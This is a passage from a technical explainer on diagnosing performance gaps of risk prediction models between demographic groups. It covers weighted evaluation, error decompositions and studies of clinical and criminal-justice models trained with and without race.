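| False negative rate | 50/350 = 0.14 | 0/500 = 0 | 100/500 = 0.20 |
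| False positive rate | 200/650 = 0.31 | 500/500 = 1.00 | 100/500 = 0.20 |

This time matching changes nothing, because the groups already have the same mix of X. Omitting A lowers group 1's false positive rate from 1.00 to 0.20, below group 0's 0.31, because A had served as a proxy for the trait. Flipping A would reverse the gap, with rates of 1.00 for group 0 and 0.20 for group 1. Scrambling A would nearly close it, with rates of about 0.65 for group 0 and 0.60 for group 1.

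The tests give the right answer in both populations, but in the second this is partly because of the threshold. With any threshold between 20% and 60%, omitting A would not change any errors, as with the weak-test group earlier.

Omitting A also leaves group 1 slightly worse off, even though the gap in false positive rates falls from 69 points to 11. A hospital that flags patients at 18% risk treats one missed case as being as bad as about 4.6 false alarms (82/18). In group 1, omitting A prevents 400 false alarms but adds 100 missed cases, which by that standard are as bad as 456 false alarms.

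### Six ways for groups to differ

Population one has covariate shift, and population two has outcome shift. Pfohl and colleagues draw these and four other kinds of population as causal graphs, with arrows from causes to effects. A two-headed arrow between A and another variable stands for an unobserved cause that is more common in one group.

| Kind of difference | Direction | Differs between groups | Same in both groups |
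|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X causes Y | how common each X is | risk at a given X |
| Outcome shift | X causes Y | risk at a given X | how common each X is |
| Complex causal shift | X causes Y | both | |
| Label shift | Y causes X | how common Y is | spread of X among the sick, and among the healthy |
| Presentation shift | Y causes X | spread of X among the sick or the healthy | how common Y is |
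| Complex anticausal shift | Y causes X | both | |

The first three suit covariates that cause disease, such as smoking, and the last three suit symptoms and blood markers, which result from disease. If liver injury shows up more mildly in women's blood markers, that is a presentation shift. If the disease is also less common among the women in the data, the shift is a complex anticausal one.

An analyst can't always tell from the records alone which graph is right. The weak-test group from the first section has as many positive tests and as many sick people as the reference group, and differs only in how often the sick people are the ones who test positive. Outcome shift and presentation shift explain this difference equally well. To choose between them, the analyst has to know whether the test measures a cause of the disease or an effect of it.

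Of the six kinds, only covariate shift makes the risk at a given X the same in both groups. Under label shift, sick people have the same symptoms in either group, but the disease is rarer in one group, so a person in that group with a given X is less likely to have it. A group-aware model will therefore put weight on A.

### What an analyst has to hold fixed

Write R for the model's score and V for some variable that the analyst could balance between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues base their analysis on one condition:

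$$\{R, Y\} \perp A \mid V$$

The condition means that among people with the same V, each combination of score and outcome is equally common in every group. Error rates, AUROC and calibration depend only on scores and outcomes, so if the condition holds, giving V the same distribution in each group closes every gap. In that case, Pfohl and colleagues say that V explains the gap.

They use the graphs to work out which V is enough. In the table, a model is "optimal" if it gives the true risk for the inputs it receives.

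| Kind of difference | Model | What explains the gap if the model is optimal | What explains it if the model is not optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | group-blind | X or R | X |
| Covariate shift | group-aware | X or R | nothing |
| Label shift | group-blind | Y | Y |
| Label shift | group-aware | R | nothing |
| Any of the other four | group-blind | nothing | nothing |
| Any of the other four | group-aware | R | nothing |

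"Nothing" here means that none of the three variables is guaranteed to work.

The entries for X follow because a group-blind model's score depends on X alone. Two people with the same X get the same score, even if the model is bad, and under covariate shift they also have the same risk. A group-aware model can give them different scores, and if it has learned a spurious weight on A, balancing X won't remove the resulting gap. Under label shift, the same argument applies to Y. Sick people have the same distribution of X in both groups, so a group-blind model gives them the same distribution of scores.

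R behaves differently because, when a group-aware model is optimal, a score of 30% means a 30% risk in every group. Any remaining gap comes from how many people in each group have each score, which is again infra-marginality. Finding that R explains a gap therefore rules out miscalibration between the groups, but it doesn't show whether their risks differ because of covariates, an unobserved trait, or both.

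### Weighted evaluation step by step

Pfohl and colleagues don't pair people up. They reweight the whole population until it has the same distribution of V as group a, and compare its performance with the group's own. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$\frac{P(V = v \mid A = a)}{P(V = v)} = \frac{P(A = a \mid V = v)}{P(A = a)}$$

The bottom of the right-hand side is the same for everyone, so each person's weight only has to be proportional to $P(A = a \mid V)$. When V is X, that is the propensity score. For a performance measure $m$, the weighted result and the test statistic are

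$$M_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad T_a = E[m \mid A = a] - M_a$$

In population one, group 1 includes 200 of the 700 people with X = 1 and 800 of the 1,300 with X = 0, so the weights are 2/7 and 8/13. Of all 700 people with X = 1, 420 are sick, and their weighted count is 420 × 2/7 = 120. Of all 1,300 with X = 0, 130 are sick, and their weighted count is 130 × 8/13 = 80. The model misses the sick people with X = 0, so the weighted false negative rate is 80/(120 + 80) = 0.40. Group 1's own rate is also 0.40, so $T_1$ is zero.

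In population two, every weight is one half, so the weighted population is the two groups pooled. With the group-aware model, the pooled false positive rate is 700/1,150 = 0.61, so $T_1$ is 1.00 − 0.61 = 0.39.

Testing whether $T_a$ differs from zero tests the null hypothesis $\{R, Y\} \perp A \mid V$. If V is X and the model is group-blind, this reduces to $Y \perp A \mid X$, meaning that group membership adds no information about the outcome once the covariates are known. This is a claim about the population, and the model is only a means of testing it. If V is R, the null hypothesis is that the scores are calibrated between the groups, which the fairness literature also calls sufficiency.

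A $T_a$ of zero is weaker evidence than a clearly non-zero value. Two groups can have the same false negative rate at one threshold while their scores and outcomes differ elsewhere, so a zero on one measure does not establish the condition.

Some algebra shows who contributes to the statistic. Suppose $m$ is a plain average over people, such as the overall error rate, and write $m_a(v)$ and $m_{\text{rest}}(v)$ for its average at $V = v$ inside and outside group a. Then

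$$T_a = \sum_v P(v \mid a)\,\bigl[1 - P(a \mid v)\bigr]\,\bigl[m_a(v) - m_{\text{rest}}(v)\bigr]$$

The middle factor is the share of people at that v who belong to some other group. Anyone whose V occurs only in their own group therefore contributes nothing. For example, a gynecology patient drops out of a comparison by sex, as she does in matching. The same factor makes $T_a$ smaller than the gap between groups, because group a is part of the population it is compared with. In population two, the gap was 69 points and $T_1$ was 39. For a large majority group, $T_a$ will be close to zero almost regardless of how the other groups fare.

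Another option is to divide by $P(A = a \mid V)$, which reweights group a to match the whole population. Qureshi and colleagues used a ratio of two such probabilities, which reweights one group to match another. If a man's record has a 99% probability of being a woman's, the ratio counts him as 99 people, and a single error on him can dominate the result. Weights proportional to $P(A = a \mid V)$ can't exceed one before rescaling, which is why Pfohl and colleagues prefer them.

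### Simulations with a known source

To check the table, the team simulated each of the six kinds of population, plus one in which X almost determines the group. Each had 70,000 people and one numerical covariate. For each population, the team trained boosted decision trees on 50,000 people and tested them on the other 20,000, once without A, once with A as an input, and once with a separate model for each group.

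The covariate shift simulation shows that even an optimal model can have a large gap between groups. X averages −2 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a given X carries the same risk in both. The true risk exceeds the team's 50% threshold only when X is above zero, which is the case for half of group 1 and about 2% of group 0. Among people who have the outcome, an optimal model would therefore find roughly 60% in group 1 and roughly 4% in group 0.

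The results largely matched the theory. For group-blind models, balancing X removed the differences only under covariate shift and when the groups were almost separate, and balancing Y removed them only under label shift. With R balanced, $T_a$ was indistinguishable from zero wherever the model was calibrated in each group and clearly non-zero elsewhere. The pattern was the same for AUROC, sensitivity, positive predictive value and several other measures.

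They also ran, in effect, an omission test, comparing the models with and without A. Including A lowered log loss (a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened) in every setting except covariate shift and the almost separate groups. Sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) didn't both improve. Often one rose and the other fell, as in population two, where the model with A flagged everyone in group 1, sick or healthy. An analyst who looked only at false positives in such a test would conclude that A had done harm, and one who looked only at false negatives would conclude that it had helped.

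These simulations are a fairly easy test. In the outcome shift population, a higher X raises the risk in group 0 and lowers it in group 1, and the presentation shift population contains a similar reversal. Real groups seldom differ that starkly. A method that failed with 20,000 test cases and such opposite relationships would be useless, but success is little evidence of how small a difference the method can detect. The team also held the estimated weights fixed when computing confidence intervals, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the weights.

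### Income and public insurance in California

Pfohl and colleagues then applied the same procedure to five years of California data from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. The two tasks were to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year and whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. The race category "Other" combines American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

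| | People in income task | Earn over $50,000 | People in insurance task | Have public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 104,642 | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 41,090 | 51% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 317,534 | 39% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 20,734 | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 8,590 | 40% |
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 236,842 | 30% |

Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs helped income prediction only a little, and balancing the covariates explained more of the performance differences. For public insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved prediction for nearly every group, and balancing the covariates generally did not explain the differences. Income therefore looks closer to population one, and insurance to population two.

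That fits what the survey records. The income task includes occupation, education, weekly hours and class of worker, which together give a good deal of information about pay. The insurance task has no direct record of whether a person's employer offers coverage, or whether an eligible person ever applied, and either could differ between groups. This is a guess about the unobserved traits, though, because nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, and the test can detect that something is missing but can't identify what it is.

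The covariates also include strong indicators of ethnicity, such as place of birth in the income task and ancestry in the insurance task. These reduce overlap, which pushes $T_a$ toward zero. The insurance result is more convincing because differences remained despite this effect. Some of the agreement in the income task may only mean that the method had few comparable people.

Without race and ethnicity, the income model's scores did not mean the same thing for the "Other" group as for everyone else. Adding the group label did not fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. "Other" makes up less than 1% of the data, and Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted it poorly. An omission test would have missed this problem because the gap was much the same with and without the label.

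### When the test gives a false pass

That poor fit is an example of a wider problem mentioned in the first section. Under covariate shift, balancing X equalizes the errors of any group-blind model, even a badly fitted one. Suppose a model in population one has learned the relationship backwards and flags only people with X = 0. It misses 300 of 350 sick people in group 0 (86%) and 120 of 200 in group 1 (60%). Weighting removes this difference, so the model passes, although almost any other model would be better. Balancing R can also miss a poor fit, because a badly fitted model can still be calibrated in each group. For example, a model that ignores X and gives everyone their group's average risk would pass.

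Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mostly concerns optimal models, and they leave separating poor fit from unavoidable error to later work. An analyst therefore needs other evidence that the model is good before interpreting a $T_a$ of zero. Learning curves or a separate model for each group could provide some of that evidence.

Balancing X also "explained" the differences in a simulation where the two groups barely overlapped. Their averages on X were four standard deviations apart, and X still raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. The formula for $T_a$ gives nearly everyone a weight of zero in the comparison, because nearly everyone has a V that occurs only in their own group. The omission test fails for such groups too, as the first section explained.

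### Selection bias

Everything so far assumes that the data represent the population. But hospital records cover only people who came to the hospital, and lending records include repayment only for people who got a loan. Pfohl and colleagues add a variable S to the graphs, which equals one if a person is in the data. A model trained on the selected people is still right for the whole population if, among people with the same inputs, being in the data is unrelated to the outcome.

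| Being in the data depends on | Optimal group-aware model | Optimal group-blind model |
|---|---|---|
| X, A or both | Calibrated for every group in the full population | The same, but only under covariate shift |
| Y alone | Scores are off, but a given score still means the same risk in every group | The same, but only under covariate shift |
| Y together with X or A | No guarantee | No guarantee |

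The last row is the dangerous case. In one of their simulations, healthy people enter the data with probability 0.8 in both groups, but sick people enter with probability 0.5 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1. Doctors who are slower to refer sick women than sick men would create this pattern.

Suppose that at some value of X the true risk is 40% in both groups. The risk recorded in the data is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.48) = 29% in group 0 and 0.10/(0.10 + 0.48) = 17% in group 1. A weighted evaluation would correctly find that the recorded risks differ at the same X, but an analyst would wrongly infer an unobserved trait from that difference. The opposite error is also possible. If the true risks are 33% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, the recorded risk is 24% in both. The trait is real and its effect is large, but no test in this report would detect it because the recorded risks are identical.

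More data of the same kind would not help. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when the data are unrepresentative, ordinary comparisons between groups and tests of conditional independence may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how people got into the data. Those assumptions have to come from outside the data, for example from a referral audit or a follow-up of people who never came in.

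### Splitting the gap into parts

Weighted evaluation tests whether X explains a gap, but it's often more useful to know how much of the gap X explains. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) provides a related method for measuring this. The method is meant to explain why a model does worse in a new place than where it was trained, but it can also be applied to two groups instead of two places.

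Write $\ell_a(x)$ for the average error among members of group a with X = x. The method needs a shared distribution S that puts most weight on values of X common in both groups. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' distributions of X, their main choice is

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_0(x)\,p_1(x)}{p_0(x) + p_1(x)}$$

The gap in average error is then a sum of three steps, from group 0 to the shared distribution, from one group's errors to the other's, and from the shared distribution to group 1:

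$$E_1[\ell_1] - E_0[\ell_0] = \bigl(E_S[\ell_0] - E_0[\ell_0]\bigr) + E_S[\ell_1 - \ell_0] + \bigl(E_1[\ell_1] - E_S[\ell_1]\bigr)$$

Nobody can sample from S directly, so the team trains a classifier to tell the two places apart and uses its output as weights. Each person's weight is proportional to how much they resemble people from the other place. When the classifier distinguishes groups instead of places, its output is the propensity score.

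If the groups are the same size and the performance measure is a plain average, the middle term is $T_1$ multiplied by a constant. As this would predict, Pfohl and colleagues got largely the same results when they reran their simulations with these weights. The decomposition adds the first and last terms. The overall error rates in the simulated populations split as follows.

| | Population one | Population two, model with A | Population two, model without A |
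|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Error rate, group 1 | 16% | 50% | 20% |
| Group 0 to shared X | −5.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Different errors at the same X | 0 | +25 points | −5 points |
| Shared X to group 1 | −3.5 points | 0 | 0 |

In population one, the two covariate terms account for the whole difference in overall error rate. This difference favors group 1, even though the model misses far more of that group's sick members, because the overall error rate also counts false alarms. A decomposition of one measure therefore can't replace a decomposition of another.

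Population two shows why the omission test is still useful alongside this method. The middle term assumes that the model treats people with the same X alike. A group-aware model doesn't, so the term's 25 points mix the effect of the trait on outcomes with the effect of the model's use of A. Running the decomposition again without A gives −5 points. The 30-point difference comes from the higher scores the model gave group 1.

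Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data. They trained a model to predict who has a job in West Virginia and deliberately left out education. The model was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop to different outcomes at the same X, which is what leaving out education should produce. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. This is about as close as real data come to demonstrating the effect of an unobserved trait, because the researchers knew which trait was missing and could restore it.

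They also varied who was in the training data. A model trained only on people up to age 25 was right 66% of the time on the general population, and the method attributed most of the loss to the last term, which covers errors on kinds of people rarely or never seen in training. Training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, the method attributed more of the loss to the first term, and giving older people in the existing data more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

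For comparisons by sex, the last term has an advantage over matching. Matching dropped the 69% of women in St Louis who had no male match. A decomposition would keep most of their errors in the total and report them as a covariate difference, though it would not show whether those errors were unavoidable. Cai and colleagues caution that the split between the first and last terms is somewhat arbitrary, so it's safer to add the two than to interpret them separately.

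### Tracing the gap to single variables

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version of this method for splitting a gap in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published one in 1973. Oaxaca split the wage gap between men and women into a part that comes from differences in characteristics such as schooling and a part that comes from different pay for the same characteristics.

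For model errors, the published version of *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, with Singh, Xia and colleagues as its authors, gives the formula. If the average error is a linear function of the covariates in each group, with coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, the gap is

$$\beta_0^\top\bigl(E_1[X] - E_0[X]\bigr) + (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^\top E_1[X]$$

A straight line always fits when the only covariate is 0 or 1. In population one, the error rate is 0.1 + 0.3X in both groups, so the first part is 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.09, which is the whole gap, and the second part is zero. In population two, with the group-aware model, the error rate is 0.1 + 0.3X in group 0 and 0.8 − 0.6X in group 1, and the second part is the whole 25-point gap.

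The formula also divides each part among the variables, but this division depends on how the variables are coded. In population two, the constant contributes 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.70 and X contributes (−0.6 − 0.3) × 0.5 = −0.45. Swapping the coding, so that X = 1 means what X = 0 meant before, changes the constant's contribution to −0.20 and X's to +0.45. The population and the 25-point total are the same, but X now counts as widening the gap instead of shrinking it.

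Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, the preprint of the same work, drop the straight line. They first split the gap into three parts: baseline variables such as age and sex, the other covariates given the baseline, and outcomes given all of them. To score a set of variables s for the third part, they ask what would happen if the outcomes had shifted only in a way that depends on s and on the model-free risk in the original population. With $\Delta(x)$ as the actual change in error at x and $\Delta_s(x)$ as the change under this restricted shift, the score is

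$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{E\bigl[(\Delta_s(X) - \Delta(X))^2\bigr]}{E\bigl[\Delta(X)^2\bigr]}$$

A score of one means a shift in those variables alone reproduces the change in errors everywhere. Each variable's importance is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the score across all possible sets of the other variables.

They also tested this on cases where they knew the answer. In one simulation, they directly changed the distribution of only one variable, and a second variable shifted because it depended on the first. Their method gave more importance to the first variable, while the three methods they compared it with gave more to the second.

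The team used real records to study a model that predicts whether patients will return to a San Francisco hospital within 30 days. It was right 70% of the time for patients in general and 53% for patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from covariates, especially two diagnosis codes related to drugs and to substance use or mental illness in remission. Clinicians found that plausible, since more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. Comparing averages would have helped little, because nearly every variable differed between the two groups.

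A second model, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana, predicted public insurance coverage, a task much like the California one. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. This time most of the drop arose because people with the same covariates had different chances of being covered in the two states, and annual income mattered most. Feng and colleagues suggest the cost of living as an explanation. Different state rules on who qualifies at a given income would produce the same result, and the decomposition can't separate the two explanations.

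The same would be true of a gap by race or sex. According to Singh and colleagues, a variable might have high importance for outcomes because its effect really differs, because people measured it or defined the outcome differently, or because a predictor is missing. So the method can narrow the search to a variable such as income, but someone still has to find out what is different about it. Like matching, the method needs overlap, and it can't divide the baseline variables' share of the gap among them.

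All these decompositions also explain an average, which can hide a subgroup that fares much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first searches for any sufficiently large subgroup in which performance has dropped too far, then tests which variables could explain the drop.

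## Hospital admission and cancer recurrence models trained with and without race

Dropping the attribute was only a way to find the source of a gap in the simulated populations, but for clinical tools it is also a practical decision. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race and ethnicity from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean.

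An omission test on such a tool should use the same training records, settings, threshold and test patients for the models with and without race, so that race is the only difference. This is simple with a regression, because the same data always give the same weights. A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on the records in random order, so even two networks with identical inputs will make different predictions for some patients.

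Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, controlled for this by giving both networks the same starting weights, apart from the extra ones for race, and training them on the same batches of records. They did this 50 times and averaged the predictions.

### How other covariates take over

Suppose the true risk is $\alpha + \beta X + \gamma A$, and that the best straight-line prediction of A from X has slope $\delta$. A linear model retrained without A gives X the weight

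$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

For example, suppose each decade of age raises the chance of admission by 4 percentage points, and belonging to group 1 lowers it by 6. Group 1 is younger, and its share of patients falls by 5 percentage points with each decade of age. A model trained without A gives age a weight of 4 + (−6 × −0.05) = 4.3 points per decade. The extra 0.3 points come from older patients being less likely to belong to group 1, not from aging itself, but the model applies them to older patients in both groups.

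Age has become a proxy for group membership. Here, "proxy" means a covariate whose weight changes because the attribute is missing. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds definitions of the term based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions.

Many weak proxies can combine into a strong one. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) examined a model of crime in US communities. The input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73 with it, but a combination of 58 of the 90 inputs reached 0.85, so dropping one suspicious input would have changed little.

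Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep X from serving as a proxy for A. The analyst trains the model with A, so that X keeps the weight $\beta$, and then gives everyone the same value of A when making predictions. In the example, age would keep its 4 points. Comparing this version with the model retrained without A shows how much of A's effect shifted to X.

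### Admissions from a Boston emergency department

Licoppe and colleagues used 376,211 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019. Their networks predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient, using age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, time and mode of arrival, and triage urgency grade. Adding race raised the overall AUROC from 0.838 to 0.839 and left accuracy at 76.8%, but it shifted errors between groups. The positive predictive values in the table are calculated from the study's other figures.

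| Without race → with race | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually admitted | 43.5% | 28.4% | 25.1% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Average change in score (points) | +1.9 | −3.1 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.647 → 0.654 | 0.535 → 0.432 | 0.489 → 0.389 | 0.580 → 0.545 | 0.584 → 0.552 |
| Specificity | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
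| Positive predictive value | 74% → 74% | 65% → 71% | 62% → 69% | 72% → 73% | 72% → 74% |

AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If race lowers every Black patient's score by the same small amount, the order among Black patients stays the same. Only pairs of patients from different groups with nearly equal scores switch order, and some of these switches improve the ranking while others worsen it.

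Sensitivity depends on how many admitted patients score above the threshold, and a small average change in scores can move many of them across it. If race multiplies a patient's odds of admission by 0.74, a score of 5% falls by about 1 point, but a score of 50% falls to 43%. With a 50% threshold, patients who scored between 50% and 57% before are no longer flagged. If a tenth of admitted Black patients were in that range, sensitivity for Black patients falls by 10 points.

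By a rough calculation, adding race removed a net of about 1,510 Black patients from the flagged list, and the hospital had admitted 49% of them. It also removed a net of about 540 Hispanic patients, of whom the hospital had admitted 43%. If the threshold was the usual 50%, these patients belonged just below it, and the model without race had been scoring them slightly too high. Adding race put a net of about 520 White patients on the list, but the hospital had admitted only 41% of them, so by the same reasoning they belonged below the threshold too.

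The calibration curves fit this account. Both versions were fairly well calibrated in every group, although they overestimated the highest risks. Adding race lowered the scores of Hispanic patients, and to a lesser extent Black patients, in the middle of the range, where a threshold is likely to be.

Adding race doubled the gap in sensitivity between White and Black patients from 11 to 22 points, but shrank the gap in positive predictive value from about 10 points to 3. Licoppe and colleagues emphasize the sensitivity gap and warn that a model with race may underestimate Black and Hispanic patients' need for admission. But the models predict whether the hospital admitted a patient, which may differ from whether the patient needed admission. If doctors sent home Black patients who should have stayed, the model with race learned to do the same, and the higher scores from the model without race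 were closer to what those patients needed. If Black patients were less ill than White patients with the same triage record, in ways nobody wrote down, the lower scores from the model with race were right. We can't tell from the admission records which explanation is correct.

The team ran two further checks. They duplicated records at random until every group was as large as the White group, and then retrained. The average change for White patients grew from 1.9 to 3.2 points, and for Black patients it shrank from −3.1 to −1.5. This is to be expected, because White patients no longer dominated the average risk that a model without race predicts. (The study's abstract gives these balanced figures alongside effect sizes from the unbalanced data.)

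A scramble test on the balanced data reduced the average changes to between −0.3 and +0.8 points. This confirms that the changes came through the race labels and not from training noise. The test shows little else, because scrambling gives every group the same mix of labels, so the labels' effects largely average out.

The study calls the changes for White, Black and Hispanic patients large, with standardized effect sizes of 1.00, −1.23 and −1.35. The 3.1-point change for Black patients, with an effect size of 1.23, implies a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Patients' risks must vary far more than that for the AUROC to reach 0.84, so the changes are not large compared with the differences between patients. The changes in sensitivity better show how much these changes matter.

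### Colorectal cancer recurrence in Southern California

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, were more favorable to using race as an input. They studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer in one health system. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, and 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients.

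The team fitted four versions of a Cox regression, which models the time until an event:

- The race-neutral version left race out.
- The race-sensitive version added race and let its effect depend on the cancer's stage.
- The interaction version let the effect of every covariate depend on race.
- The race-stratified version was a separate model for each group.

They flagged anyone with a risk above 5%, a low threshold chosen because missing a recurrence does much more harm than an unnecessary test. Each cell below gives the false negative rate, then the false positive rate.

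| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-neutral | 3.1% / 69.1% | 8.3% / 65.0% | 12.0% / 70.0% | 10.0% / 64.4% |
| Race-sensitive | 7.9% / 64.1% | 7.0% / 74.9% | 9.2% / 75.7% | 1.6% / 81.9% |
| Interaction | 8.1% / 63.7% | 8.5% / 64.6% | 10.2% / 82.6% | 7.6% / 70.6% |
| Race-stratified | 8.4% / 61.6% | 8.3% / 69.0% | 8.3% / 85.7% | 9.5% / 70.6% |

Adding race shifts scores and errors as it did in Boston, but in the opposite direction. The minority groups have more recurrences, so the race-sensitive model raises their scores, misses fewer of their recurrences and gives them more false alarms. It lowers White patients' scores, so it misses more of their recurrences and gives them fewer false alarms.

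The next table gives the difference between the best and worst group on each measure, in percentage points except for AUROC.

| | Race-neutral | Race-sensitive | Interaction | Race-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.1 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Negative predictive value | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| False negative rate | 8.9 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
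| False positive rate | 5.6 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 24.1 |

The race-sensitive model has the smallest differences in the first three rows and in calibration, so Khor and colleagues concluded that including race made the model fairer. But it doesn't have the smallest difference in either error rate, and the gap in false positives tripled. That is the only comparison between the race-neutral and race-sensitive models in the table where the confidence intervals don't overlap. The AUROC gap narrowed because the AUROC for Black patients, which had been the highest, fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and no group's AUROC rose.

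Only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence, so the fall in their false negative rate from 10.0% to 1.6% represents about five people. Small groups also explain why the two most flexible models did worse. Both lowered the AUROC for Hispanic and Asian patients to 0.68, and the interaction model's predictions for Asian patients were far too extreme.

The calibration result is stronger. Among Black patients, the race-neutral model had a calibration slope of 1.51, meaning that its scores were too close together, so it overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk patients. The model that included race and its interaction with stage had a slope of 1.09, close to the ideal of 1.

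Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts the recurrences a model finds and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. Adding race raised net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients and lowered it for White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, treating everyone as high-risk gave a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than any of the four models.

### When a risk factor means less in one group

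*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) suggests that a model might need race because medical records unevenly capture family history of colorectal cancer, a known risk factor. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, found that the availability and completeness of this history differed by race, ethnicity, sex and preferred language.

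Zink and colleagues used a survey of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know, even though they developed the cancer slightly more often. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer within ten years among White participants, but had almost no association among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98).

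A race-blind model must give family history the same weight for everyone. Here that weight was 26% higher odds, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The race-adjusted model let the weight differ by race and included race as a separate predictor. Overall AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, but calibration improved for both groups. The race-blind model had underestimated Black participants' risk, and adding race raised their share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

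Missing family histories probably explain only part of this. If 8.4% of Black participants had a family history, the same rate as among White participants, then about 2.5% of all Black participants had one but didn't report it. They would be a small minority of the 94% with no reported history, and would raise that group's average risk by about 2%. The odds ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.71, still far above 0.98. Even if 20% of Black participants had a family history, it would fall only to about 1.57. False reports, such as naming the wrong cancer, would weaken the relationship much more. Zink and colleagues acknowledge other kinds of misreporting, and their results held when they coded the answers differently.

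Among people with no known family history, the race-adjusted model gave Black participants 38% higher odds than White participants. Nearly all of the Black participants had no known family history, so this difference must account for most of the change in who counts as high-risk. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care.

### Gaps that remain without race

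Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would drop out of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction, using 366,825 treatment episodes, in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*. Among patients who did not drop out, their best model wrongly flagged 57% of Black patients and 30% of White patients when it included race, and 47% and 32% when it did not. Removing race narrowed the gap from 27 points to 16 and barely changed AUROC.

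Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap persists because other features act as proxies for race. That is plausible, but 60% of Black patients and 53% of White patients dropped out, so a shared threshold could produce some gap even without proxies. Omitting an attribute can also widen a gap. When the team removed age instead of race, the false positive rate rose from 41% to 48% for patients over 55 and fell slightly for those aged 25 to 54.

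Another approach is to remove a suspected proxy. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, found that the risk assessment tools commonly used in criminal justice all exclude race, although nearly all their inputs are correlated with it. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied one of these tools, COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The company that makes COMPAS keeps the model secret, so Jabri could not retrain it and worked with its scores for 4,775 men in Broward County, Florida.

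Jabri used half of the men to estimate how the score varied with five features of a defendant's neighborhood, including poverty and the share of Black residents, among men with similar ages, charges and criminal records. Jabri then subtracted the part associated with these neighborhood features from the other half's scores and flagged the same number of people as before.

| | COMPAS score | Neighborhood part removed |
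|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate, Black | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, White | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate, Black | 28.1% | 29.9% |
| False negative rate, White | 54.2% | 49.0% |

The gap in false positives fell from 29 points to 20 with almost no loss of accuracy, though more of the narrowing came from an increase in false positives among White defendants than from a decrease among Black defendants. Neighborhood accounted for about a fifth of the difference in average scores between Black and White defendants.

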